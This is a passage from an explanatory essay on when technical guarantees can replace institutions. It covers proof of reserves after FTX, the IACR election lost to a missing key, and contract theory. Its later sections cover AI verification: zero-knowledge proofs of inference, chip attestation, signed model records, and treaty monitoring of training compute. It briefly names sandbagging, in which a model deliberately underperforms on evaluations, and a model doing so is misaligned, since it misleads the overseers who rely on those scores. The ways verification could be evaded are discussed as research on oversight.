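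If an exchange leaves out Dan's account, Ana, Ben and Chloe still get correct results, and only Dan could discover the omission by checking. If each customer has a 5% chance of checking, an exchange that leaves out one large account has a 95% chance of going undetected. If it hides the same amount by leaving out 100 small accounts, that chance falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A dishonest exchange would therefore leave out a few large accounts whose owners never log in.

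A false account with a negative balance cancels out part of what the exchange owes to real people. A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this by showing that every balance in the tree is zero or more, without revealing any of them. Such a proof can't detect a loan agreement that the exchange keeps secret.

Proof of reserves became popular after FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX had passed billions of dollars of customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and about $8 billion was missing. Advocates of proof of reserves see this as a failure of conventional oversight, since accounting firms had approved FTX's accounts for 2021 and no regulator stepped in before customers rushed to withdraw. They argue that if customers had expected a regular proof of reserves, FTX couldn't have produced the coins, and customers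 would have learned of the shortfall while it was smaller. They also point out that any customer can check a hash tree, whereas to rely on an audit she has to trust a firm that the exchange pays.

They have a good point, since FTX owed far more coins than it held, and even a refusal to publish would have been a warning. But the argument assumes that FTX would have listed its debts honestly. Former colleagues testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that FTX's software let Alameda's account, unlike other customers', fall far below zero. If FTX had built a simple tree from its own records, Alameda's negative balance would have cancelled out much of what FTX owed everybody else, as in the last row of the table.

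On 8 March 2023 staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, warned investors to treat these reports with "extreme caution". PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023) says the reports probably don't cover the exchange's debts or show whether it borrowed the assets. Each report describes a single moment, so the exchange could lend out the coins an hour later. The reports also provide no assurance that the company is well run. In some of these engagements the exchange's managers decide which procedures the accountants carry out and whether to publish the results.

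CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023) names Kraken, Crypto.com and Binance among the exchanges that had used such checks. Accountants were evidently nervous about them too. Mazars stopped work for all its crypto clients within weeks of Binance hiring it, according to The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies*.

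The warning is a little too broad, because a tree with totals covers debts to customers, which a plain list of assets does not. Its other objections are right, and better cryptography would resolve few of them. Proof of reserves can show that coins exist and that a particular customer is on the list. Someone with the power to demand contracts and bank records still has to look for the exchange's other debts, and if the exchange fails, a bankruptcy court has to divide what is left.

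### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research elects its leaders with an online system called Helios. Each voter's computer encrypts the vote before sending it. Helios publishes the encrypted ballots, so voters can check that theirs is on the list and anyone can check the count. This removes most of the need to trust election officials, who in a paper election open the envelopes and could misreport the result or look at how somebody voted.

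Someone still has to decrypt the total, and anyone who can do that could also decrypt individual votes. The association therefore divided the key among three trustees and required all three parts for decryption, so two dishonest trustees could learn nothing without the third.

Voting in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to Briefly's *Cryptology association lost key needed to run its election*. One trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, then turned out to have lost his part of the key, so nobody will ever be able to count the encrypted votes. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a statement that Gutmann (2025) forwarded to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion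 a much bigger danger than locking themselves out. A paper abstract posted by the association itself (IACR, 2024) had already cautioned that using trustees is harder than it might seem.

Helios had no way to recover from this, so the association cancelled the election, accepted Yung's resignation and started a new vote at once. Having to vote again was only a nuisance for members. After the DAO attack, by contrast, nobody had the authority to declare the result void.

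Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* reports that any two of the three parts were enough in the new election. To split a secret this way, say the number 7, one can use a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Each trustee gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one trustee alone learns nothing about the secret. Real systems use the same idea with enormous numbers.

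The change has a price. Suppose each trustee has a 2% chance of losing the key and, separately, a 2% chance of being dishonest.

| Parts needed | Chance that nobody can count the votes | Chance that dishonest trustees can read them |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With these numbers, the new rule makes another lost election about 50 times less likely and a breach of secrecy about 150 times more likely. That is surely a good trade for a society of academics choosing its officers, but the first rule might be better in a country where people go to prison for how they vote.

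## Conditions under which a technical guarantee can replace an institution

Bitcoin's nodes have enforced a limit on new coins since 2009 with very little supervision. DigiNotar had locked doors, yearly audits and a regulator, and it went bankrupt about three weeks after its break-in became public. Better cryptography doesn't explain the difference, since DigiNotar's signatures were mathematically sound. Six conditions explain most of it. A technical guarantee can take over an institution's job to the extent that:

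1. People can state the rule completely in advance. Bitcoin's limit of 21 million coins is complete, whereas the house-sale escrow had no rule for a fire.
2. The inputs are true, or the system can check them itself. A Bitcoin node can see whether a coin is unspent, but Mango Markets' code had to accept whatever price its oracle reported.
3. The people affected, or someone acting for them, can verify that the guarantee holds. Google could find Symantec's test certificates in public logs, but Gmail users in Iran had no way to inspect DigiNotar.
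4. Errors are bounded or reversible. The cryptographers who lost a key could vote again, but no cap limited how many tokens a thief could create at Resolv.
5. Someone can punish a violation. Browser makers could drop WoSign, but courts are unlikely to reach the North Korean hackers suspected of robbing Kelp.
6. Any override power is known and accountable. Arbitrum's token holders elect the council that can move anyone's ether, whereas The DAO's investors found out only after the theft who could change the ledger.

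These conditions are drawn from a small number of cases, most of them well known because something failed, so they work better as a checklist than as a theory. A guarantee that fails one condition may still be useful, but someone has to do the work that the guarantee doesn't.

### Why rules stay incomplete

Economists studied incomplete contracts long before smart contracts existed. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Coal can contain many impurities, and nobody knows in advance which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the important one. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The plant can't easily buy elsewhere, so the mine can charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal.

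Hart focuses on who has the right to decide whatever the contract left out. He calls this the residual control right and argues that owning something means having this right over it. If the plant buys the mine, it can tell the mine to supply low-ash coal. But the mine's manager then needs permission to try a new idea and may have to share the gains, so she has less reason to look for new ideas.

Werbach's *The Siren Song* argues that smart contracts magnify the problem. Their designers often try to give the residual control right to nobody, so the code's behaviour decides any case the contract did not anticipate. This favours the first person to notice the gap, as happened with The DAO.

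The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to Hart's theory. Roughly, they argue that people who can foresee their possible gains and losses don't need to describe the events that would cause them. They can agree on a procedure that penalizes lying about those gains and losses after the event. A profile of Hart on VoxEU calls this argument "devastatingly clever, and devastatingly esoteric" and credits it with changing his research. A programmer could in principle build such a procedure into a smart contract, which would make complete rules less important. But each side would have to know what the other stood to gain, calculate well and stick to the procedure afterwards, which is a lot to expect of strangers using pseudonyms.

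### Confidence, trust and checking

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. To trust someone is to choose, knowing the alternatives, to depend on a person who might let you down. To have confidence is to expect a system to work as usual, without giving the risk much thought. Parents trust a babysitter but have confidence in a cash machine, to take two examples from de Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025), in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*

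On this account, the confidence a blockchain produces still depends on trust, but in a different group of people in the background: large miners and exchanges, core developers, coin holders and regulators. In September 2019, three mining pools controlled nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power. In 2013, when two versions of Bitcoin's software disagreed and the ledger split, the biggest pools settled which ledger survived by agreeing to return to the older version.

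A guarantee that relies on its users to verify it may also weaken as they grow confident in it, because people who don't perceive a risk have no reason to look for it. Publishing the code doesn't solve this. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (Baronchelli, 2021) calls it a bit naive to assume that anybody will read the code or be able to. Baronchelli and his collaborators also found that 4% of cryptocurrency developers had worked on two or more currencies and that this group made 10% of all edits, so projects that look independent may share the same people's mistakes. A checker with money at stake, such as a bank that pays for certificate monitoring, is usually more reliable than the public.

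### A way back, and who controls it

Werbach wants commitments that are strong enough to change behaviour but that people can still override, by proper means, when they absolutely have to. He compares a blockchain to Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast and block their ears so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The ropes helped because he couldn't change his mind, but the sailors couldn't have heard him warn them if he had seen the ship heading for rocks.

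Werbach illustrates the danger with a wallet made by the company Parity. In November 2017 a user deleted a smart contract that many Ethereum wallets depended on, apparently without meaning to steal anything. More than $280 million in ether remained on the ledger, but nobody could move it. Although no thief had a rival claim to the money, it was still stuck the following summer. Much of it belonged to a project run by one of Ethereum's founders, so another fork to release it would have looked like a bailout for insiders. Werbach contrasts this with the bank failures of 2008, when insurance and established procedures kept depositors from permanently losing access to their savings.

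Making losses easy to reverse can encourage people to take bigger risks. Werbach notes that banks did this before 2008 because they expected a rescue. Where designers have the choice, it is therefore often better to limit losses, for example by capping withdrawals, than to provide a power to reverse them.

Any power to reverse errors also has to belong to somebody. De Filippi and colleagues value the equal treatment that public blockchains provide, which they call the rule of code, but it doesn't settle who should hold that power. They acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee fair rules either, and that a few people with shared keys can often upgrade a contract, though only by a procedure fixed beforehand. Users of such a contract depend on whatever restrains the people who hold the keys.

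The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, whose argument Werbach discusses, asks why anyone needs a blockchain if trusted people make its rules anyway. One answer is that trusting people with a rare emergency is much less risky than trusting them with every payment. It holds only if the emergency power stays confined to emergencies, and there are several models for doing that:

- Many national constitutions provide for a state of emergency. As Reijers and colleagues point out, the law can specify who gains power and for how long. They also warn that the Weimar Republic's president used such a provision to dissolve parliament, which helped to end democracy there.
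- ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names, had a board that critics said answered to nobody. Since 2016 an association of the groups it serves can remove directors, reject changes to its bylaws and start a review of the board's actions.
- Hart describes venture-capital contracts that give investors control of the board if a company's earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. Founders have more control when the company does well.

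The venture-capital model is closest to the objective triggers proposed for Arbitrum's council, but measuring earnings is far easier than determining whether a transfer was theft.

### Prevention, evidence and review

The conditions matter to different degrees for code that prevents an act, evidence that reveals it, and experts who vouch for a system.

| Condition | Prevention | Evidence | Review |
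|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rule | Essential, because code must do something in every case | Helpful, but a judge can interpret the record later | Helpful, but an expert can point out a bad rule |
| True or checkable inputs | Essential | Essential | Essential; the reviewer must see the version in use |
| Affected people can verify | Needed to confirm which code is running | Essential, because an unread log reveals nothing | Hard to meet, since users see only the report |
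| Bounded or reversible errors | Essential | Matters once somebody acts on the evidence | Matters for the system that the reviewer approves |
| Someone can punish | Needed for repeated attacks and for acts the code can't block | Essential for deterrence | Essential, or careless reviewers lose little |
| Accountable override | Essential | Applies to whoever runs the record | Applies to whoever can narrow or suppress the report |

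Review is the hardest to rely on because users can't easily tell a thorough review from a superficial one. Power's *The Audit Society*, subtitled *Rituals of Verification*, examines the spread of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argues that auditors often check an organisation's control procedures instead of its work, which can reassure the public without making anything safer. DigiNotar, which had a certified management system and a weak password, fits this description well.

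Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* is a critical reply, and "ritual" seems too strong for smart-contract audits, which find serious bugs. A review is probably more than a ritual if the reviewer sometimes refuses to pass a paying client and suffers a real loss after wrongly passing one. Smart-contract auditors mostly don't suffer such a loss.

### How much harm a guarantee leaves

Let *H* be the harm expected in a year without a guarantee, *c* the share of that harm the guarantee covers, and *f* the chance that it fails when needed. The remaining harm is:

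(1 − *c*)*H* + *cfH*

Suppose *H* is $100 million, and a guarantee covers 40% of it and fails 5% of the time. Then $60 million of harm falls outside the guarantee and $2 million results from its failures, which leaves $62 million. Eliminating the failures would prevent only $2 million of harm. Widening coverage to 60%, with the same failure rate, would reduce the remaining harm to $43 million.

A less reliable overseer with a wider remit can therefore do better:

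| Arrangement | Coverage | Failure rate | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee alone | 40% | 5% | $62 million |
| Regulator alone | 90% | 30% | $37 million |
| Both | 90% in total | 1.5% where they overlap, 30% elsewhere | $25.6 million |

The last row assumes that the regulator covers everything the guarantee does and that the two fail independently. Their failures would not be independent if the regulator checked less carefully because the guarantee exists, much as the Dutch supervisors relied on DigiNotar's auditor.

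The formula also treats *H* as fixed, but thieves adapt. If half the harm the guarantee prevents reappears elsewhere, for instance because thieves steal keys once the code is secure, the $62 million becomes $81 million. The formula also assumes that a failed guarantee does no damage of its own, which was untrue of Parity's wallet. Because it uses averages, it counts one loss of $100 million the same as a hundred losses of $1 million, although the single loss may be much harder to recover from.

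Coverage (*c*) is difficult to measure. Flaws that auditors had been hired to find account for about 11% of recent crypto losses, but this understates *c* because it excludes the losses that audits prevented. If every platform had been audited, that 11% would imply coverage of about 55% if auditors missed 10% of the harm within their scope, or about 29% if they missed 30%. It is impossible to tell which is right from losses alone.

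### Detection without punishment

Evidence deters people only if something happens to them when it comes out. A violator who weighs costs and benefits will hold back only if:

detection probability × punishment probability × penalty > gain

The punishment probability is the chance that a violation is punished once it has been detected. Suppose a certificate authority can make $1 million by skipping identity checks, but would lose $10 million if browsers removed it as punishment.

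| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment if detected | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | $0.6 million | No |
| 100% | 30% | $3 million | Yes |
| 100% | 5% | $0.5 million | No |
| 100% | 0% | $0 | No |

If a public log raises detection from 20% to 100%, the chance that a detected violation is punished has to exceed only 10%, rather than 50%, to deter violators. If detected violations are never punished, the log deters nobody, though it may still help victims protect themselves.

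This model assumes that the violator knows the odds, cares only about the average result, keeps the $1 million even if punished, and can pay the penalty. A company worth $3 million can't lose $10 million, so even with perfect detection, the chance of punishment would have to exceed one in three to deter a violation. Penalties also can't deter honest mistakes.

Code that blocks an act removes the gain from it, but people can still try to get past the code, so someone may still need to punish failed attempts. An attacker who risks nothing by failing can keep trying, and a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 95% chance of getting in at least once over 300 independent attempts.

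### When a flawed guarantee beats a flawed regulator

A fair comparison between technical guarantees and institutions has to include the ways institutions fail. No regulator stopped FTX in time, and the Manhattan prosecutions took years. Industries can also gain influence over the regulators who supervise them, which economists call capture. Companies have the expertise, offer officials their next jobs and care far more about each decision than the average citizen does. Officials may also take bribes or obey a government that wants to freeze an opponent's money. Bitcoin's software applies its rules without an official who could be bribed, although someone could still bribe its developers.

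People with the weakest institutions have the most reason to want a technical substitute. De Filippi and colleagues similarly argue that a shortage of trust increases the need for confidence. Conventus Law (2016), commenting on Werbach's work, expects blockchains to change little in countries with strong legal systems.

With the figures used above, the guarantee that leaves $62 million of harm does better than the regulator only if the regulator fails more than about 58% of the time. Some regulators fail that often, and a captured one may add to the harm by keeping safer competitors out of the market. Even a good regulator can be too slow. The Peraire-Bueno brothers' trade took 12 seconds, so only code could have prevented it.

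A flawed technical guarantee is the better choice when the rule is simple, most of the harm occurs inside the system, individual errors are small, and the available regulator is corrupt, absent or too slow. A flawed regulator is better when people dispute the facts or victims need compensation, because it can at least hear their cases.

A technical guarantee and an institution can often work together. Werbach (2016), in *Trust, But Verify*, argues that blockchains can supplement, complement or substitute for legal enforcement, but that separating them entirely from the law may be dangerous. Yeung (2019), in *Regulation by Blockchain*, distinguishes people who use the technology to evade the law from those who use it to make compliance easier. Regulators have good reason to resist the first use and encourage the second.

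Bad institutions can also undermine the guarantee meant to replace them. If land registry officials take bribes, a blockchain will preserve their false entries, and if the courts don't work, a buyer with perfect proof of ownership still can't evict a squatter. A Bitcoin payment avoids this problem because the coins exist only on the ledger. The case for replacing a bad institution with code is therefore strongest where the code doesn't depend on that institution, but few things people own meet that condition.

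## What AI verification tools can prove

Someone who sends a question to a hosted AI model can't tell from the reply which model wrote it. The provider may have switched to a cheaper model, or a company reselling access may have done so without the provider knowing. Regulators, similarly, mostly have to take a developer's word for how it trained a model. Researchers are working on four kinds of tool that could replace some of this trust with evidence.

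| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what must be trusted | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model, a prompt and every step of the calculation | Proof that this model gave this answer | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | About 40 to 95 times the normal computing |
| Attestation by a secure chip | The software the chip has loaded | A signed statement naming that software | The chip's maker and the chip's physical security | Low |
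| Signed records | A model file, log or description | Proof of who signed it and that nobody has changed it | The signer's honesty | Very low |
| Checks on training | Hashes, network traffic and power readings | Evidence about what a training run did and how much computing it used | The measuring devices and whoever installs them | An estimated 2–10% of the training bill, for a system nobody has built |

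### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. To prove that particular weights produced an answer, a provider does the following:

1. It publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to that exact model.
2. It runs the model on the user's prompt and records the intermediate results.
3. It restates the calculation as a huge set of equations, with lookup tables for the functions that are awkward to express as arithmetic.
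4. It produces a proof that the committed weights, the prompt and the answer satisfy all the equations.
5. The user checks the proof against the published hash, without needing the weights.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers, *r*, and compares *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*:

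```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |    r = | 1 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |        | 2 |

B × r       = (17, 23)
A × (B × r) = (63, 143)
C × r       = (63, 143)
```

If the provider had written 23 instead of 22, the last line would begin with 65 and the check would fail. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion small multiplications, while the check takes 3 million. The provider has to commit to *C* before it learns *r*, or it could invent a false *C* that passes. Many AI provers use sumcheck, a more elaborate method based on the same idea, which checks a sum of a billion terms in about 30 rounds of random questions.

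The provider needs a lot of computing resources to produce a proof because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fits on one chip only because the prover handles the model one layer at a time.

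The computing time these proofs require has fallen quickly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and it rated the method as still needing research and development. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype that handles a model with 400.7 billion weights. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 16 billion of those weights for each token, or fragment of a word. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a prover for models with about 32 billion weights that is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024.

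| System | What it proves | Largest model (weights) | Reported proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | An answer | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Sable | An answer | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Attestable | An answer | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| VeriDP | One example in privacy-protecting training | 11.2 million | Up to 8.5 seconds |

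These times come from different chips and kinds of proof, so they give only a rough comparison. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Sable's is 41 to 50 times, measured against Solberg's own software for running the same model.

Both systems prove results about a slightly different computation from the one AI companies normally run. Ordinary AI chips round numbers at each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 would come to 101. A proof needs a single right answer, so Solberg converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding. For one of the models, the converted version and the original have the same first choice of next token only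 86.3% of the time. Quality falls less than you might expect from this. On two newer models, scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.6 points of the originals'. The proof applies to the converted model, so a provider has to serve that version and report its accuracy separately.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) attempts to prove the computations of commercial AI services as they actually run, including rounding. So far this works mainly on small models, and one test on a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

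What a valid proof covers also depends on the design. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most likely one to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots use to vary their answers, and that a reply someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

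At current prices, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. That is too expensive for every chatbot reply, but an auditor can check a sample. The provider could publish a hash of each answer, then generate proofs for a random sample chosen after the hashes are published. If the provider had used the wrong model for 1% of requests, 500 proofs would have a more than 99% chance of catching it and would cost $32.

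Faster checks provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate numbers, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. In the same study, a full zkLLM proof for a model with 7 billion weights took 388 seconds. The faster method relies on statistical assumptions about what a false calculation would look like, whereas a provider could fake a full proof only by breaking the cryptography.

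### Attestation and the OpenMined pilot

A secure chip can identify the software it is running with far less overhead. The chip hashes the software as the machine starts. When the verifier sends a random number, the chip signs it together with the hash, using a private key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expected. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old signed hash.

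The chip's maker, like a certificate authority, could sign false statements that look genuine, and so could anyone who stole a chip's key. Attackers with physical access to the hardware have also undermined attestation.

Chip makers usually combine attestation with confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's operator. Nvidia's recent AI chips support it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it for state secrets, because its designers didn't set out to resist a great power. That distinction seems sensible, since a company considering cheating on a contract has far less to spend on breaking a chip than an intelligence agency.

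Harack also describes a pilot in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) and Anthropic tested whether organisations can run a joint calculation without revealing their secrets to each other. A developer wants to protect its model's weights. A tester may need to hide its questions, because questions about biological weapons can contain dangerous information and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

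In the pilot, the parties could inspect the code before it ran on private data from more than one of them. Under this arrangement, each side learns the agreed result and which code produced it without seeing the other's data. Harack presents the pilot as a demonstration of the method and reports no findings about any particular model, so the participants mainly learned that the procedure works. That is useful because developers usually let outside testers only question a model and read its replies.

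Certification by a secure chip can't make up for a bad test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, among the unsolved problems of model evaluation. The chip would accurately certify the misleading score.

### Signed records and the difference between integrity and truthfulness

Developers can sign a hash of a model's weights, a list of its training data, a description of its training and a set of test results, just as they sign software. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a standard, machine-readable version of these records that covers bias, energy use and the origin of the data. They argue that laws should determine what is acceptable and that technical standards should determine how developers demonstrate compliance.

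Cryptography can establish the integrity of a developer's record, meaning that nobody has changed it since the developer signed it, but not that the record was true in the first place. The same limit applies to entries on a blockchain. A developer can sign a statement that it removed all papers on dangerous viruses from the training data even if the papers are still there.

An outsider can often check that ordinary software matches its source code by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains that this fails for AI models, because repeating the same training doesn't produce exactly the same weights. A matching hash shows that a user has the file the developer signed, but not that the developer trained the model as recorded. Similarly, a hash can confirm that a developer has the right copy of a dataset,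 but it doesn't reveal what the dataset contains. In late 2023, researchers at Stanford identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion items that developers had used to train image generators.

Rerunning an AI program's work can catch an answer to the wrong question but may miss a made-up answer to the right one. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a system that hashes each stage of the program's work and stores the hashes on a blockchain. A challenger can repeat a stage several times and measure how close in meaning the recorded answer is to the new ones. The check accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to a different question. But when Alimoğlu recorded made-up answers to the right question, 27 of 29 passed. More repetitions didn't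 help, because the made-up answers fell within the range that the check allowed for honest variation. Setting a separate range for each answer caught 19 of the 29.

### What a lender's proof establishes

Suppose a bank's risk committee approves a credit-scoring model, and the bank publishes the model's hash. The bank lends to anyone who scores 620 or more. Maria earns $52,000 a year, but a clerk enters $25,000. She scores 588, so the bank turns her down and sends her a zero-knowledge proof that the approved model produced that score. Credit models are tiny compared with language models, so generating the proof takes little computation.

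The proof is valid, and it establishes that:

- the model with the published hash produced the score;
- the model used the application data the bank committed to, with an income of $25,000;
- the score was 588.

This helps Maria because the bank can't have scored her with a harsher model than it used for other applicants. If the bank gives her the committed data, she can also find the mistake and prove that it affected her score. The bank doesn't have to reveal how its model works.

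The proof leaves several other questions open:

- **Was the input true?** It wasn't. Her employer could supply a digitally signed payslip, which would prevent the clerk's error, but then the bank would depend on the employer's honesty and record-keeping.
- **Was this the only run?** The bank might have scored her five times with slightly different data and sent her the lowest result. A rule that it must log every run would help, if somebody checked the log.
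- **Is the model fair?** One score can't show this. The bank could prove how often the model approves men and women in a given set of test cases, but somebody has to choose the cases and the measure. As Wasi and colleagues acknowledge, no definition of fairness is right for every purpose.
- **Was the approval sound?** The committee may have approved a model that nobody had tested on people with irregular incomes. The hash identifies what they approved and has no bearing on whether they should have.
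- **Did the bank follow the score?** A loan officer could refuse an applicant who scored 700, because the proof covers the calculation and not the decision.

Maria still needs someone at the bank who can correct its record of her income and reconsider the decision. If the bank refuses, she needs an ombudsman or a court.

### How much computing, and for what

Rules on AI training often depend on the amount of computing used. The EU's AI Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. Developers report their own totals. To replace that self-reporting, a verifier would have to confirm what happened in the runs a developer declared and that there were no others.

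Proving every step of a declared training run takes far too much computation. VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a fine-tuning step as to run it, and it covers only a method that adjusts a small add-on to the model. Another kind of proof concerns the finished model rather than its training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is designed to show that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations it covers take 131 seconds, though this figure is the sum of separate benchmarks on artificial data.

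Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check the training itself by sampling:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model's design.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the cables between servers separately hash the traffic, so that the developer can't invent records of a run that never took place.
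3. After an auditor has frozen these records, the auditor picks some steps at random. The developer reruns them and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the hashes.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that is the cost of making the chips give identical results every time. The estimate is extrapolated from small tests, and they expect a usable proof of concept to take about three years. The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), all of which are important to today's leading developers.

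Sampling is also much better at confirming the total than at finding a rare violation. If a developer had fabricated 1% of a million steps, an auditor who checked 1,000 of them would almost certainly notice. If the developer had slipped forbidden data into ten steps, the same audit would have about a 1% chance of finding any of them.

Inspectors can look for undeclared runs by comparing declared work with physical measurements such as power use. If these measurements are accurate to within 5%, the operator of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, could hide about 5 × 10²³ operations a month. At that rate, it would take about 19 months to reach the EU threshold in secret. With 100,000 chips and the same 5% error, it would take less than two months, so the biggest data centres need the most precise measurement.

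Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies don't want foreigners to inspect them.

### Six layers, three of them made of people

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Their answer is to combine six largely independent layers:

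1. security features inside AI chips, which could keep a log of what the chips do;
2. taps on the network cables, which record data passing between chips for comparison with the declared work;
3. sensors for things like power use, together with reruns of part of the declared work;
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. intelligence gathering by each state.

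They include people partly because the devices aren't ready. They expect that a determined state could get round the first three layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews, by contrast, have long precedents and need little new technology. Staff can also expose any kind of violation. For example, a power meter in a declared data centre can't detect an undeclared data centre elsewhere, but an electrician who worked at the undeclared site could report it.

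The technical layers depend on physical inspection, though it isn't a separate layer. Both sides have to examine the taps before anyone installs them. They also need jointly guarded computers to analyse the data and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design.

The effectiveness of the human layers is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of speaking up, a secret shared by 200 people would be exposed 87% of the time, and one shared by 20 only 18% of the time. A government that frightens its engineers could lower both figures and undermine the interviews, so layers four and five are less independent of each other than a network tap and a whistleblower would be.

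Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. A device that monitors chips might also be able to switch them off, which would give whoever controls it power over another country's AI industry. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

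## The claim that verification makes AI oversight unnecessary

People who want AI systems to be verifiable disagree about what verification is for. Some companies that work on cryptographic verification present it as an alternative to heavy regulation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro wants mathematical proofs to constrain powerful AI systems directly, because he expects lawsuits and human supervisors to fail. Researchers who design verification for treaties mostly want it so that governments can enforce rules. Only the companies come close to claiming that AI needs no overseer, and they qualify that claim.

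### Proofs instead of regulation

Felix Xu writes in *Verifiable AI* that zero-knowledge proofs can ensure integrity "even in an environment with minimal regulatory oversight". Xu founded ARPA Network, which has a commercial interest in such cryptography, and he was responding to a US government that had put fast AI development ahead of regulation. He leaves some room for government oversight, writing that the industry shouldn't rely solely on it. Nexus, a company that builds proof software, makes a softer version of the claim in its own *Verifiable AI*. It calls diverse teams and internal review boards important but objects that they depend on trust in institutions, whereas proofs offer technical guarantees.

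They are right that a proof is better than a company's word about which model it is running. But Xu's own example of a possible failure is a market crash caused by a flawed AI model. Suppose an investment fund proves that every order it places comes from its published trading model, and the model has a flaw that makes it sell whenever prices fall. The proofs would remain valid throughout the crash. Investigators could establish afterwards which model placed the orders, but someone would still have to halt trading and decide who pays for the losses.

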